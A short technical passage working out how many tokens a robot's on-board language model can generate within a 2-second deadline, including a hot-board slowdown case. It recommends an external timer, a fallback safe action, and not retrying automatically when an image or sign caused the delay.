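If the total time is 2 seconds, other software takes 0.4 seconds, the prompt takes 0.3 and each token takes 0.04, the limit is 32 tokens. On a hot board that slowed down as much as the Jetson in the heat tests, the limit would be 19. The developer should use the lower figure and choose an answer format that fits within it.

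A timer outside the model has to enforce the deadline, and the robot needs a safe action that doesn't depend on the late answer. The robot also shouldn't repeat the request automatically, because the sign or image that caused the delay may still be in front of the camera.
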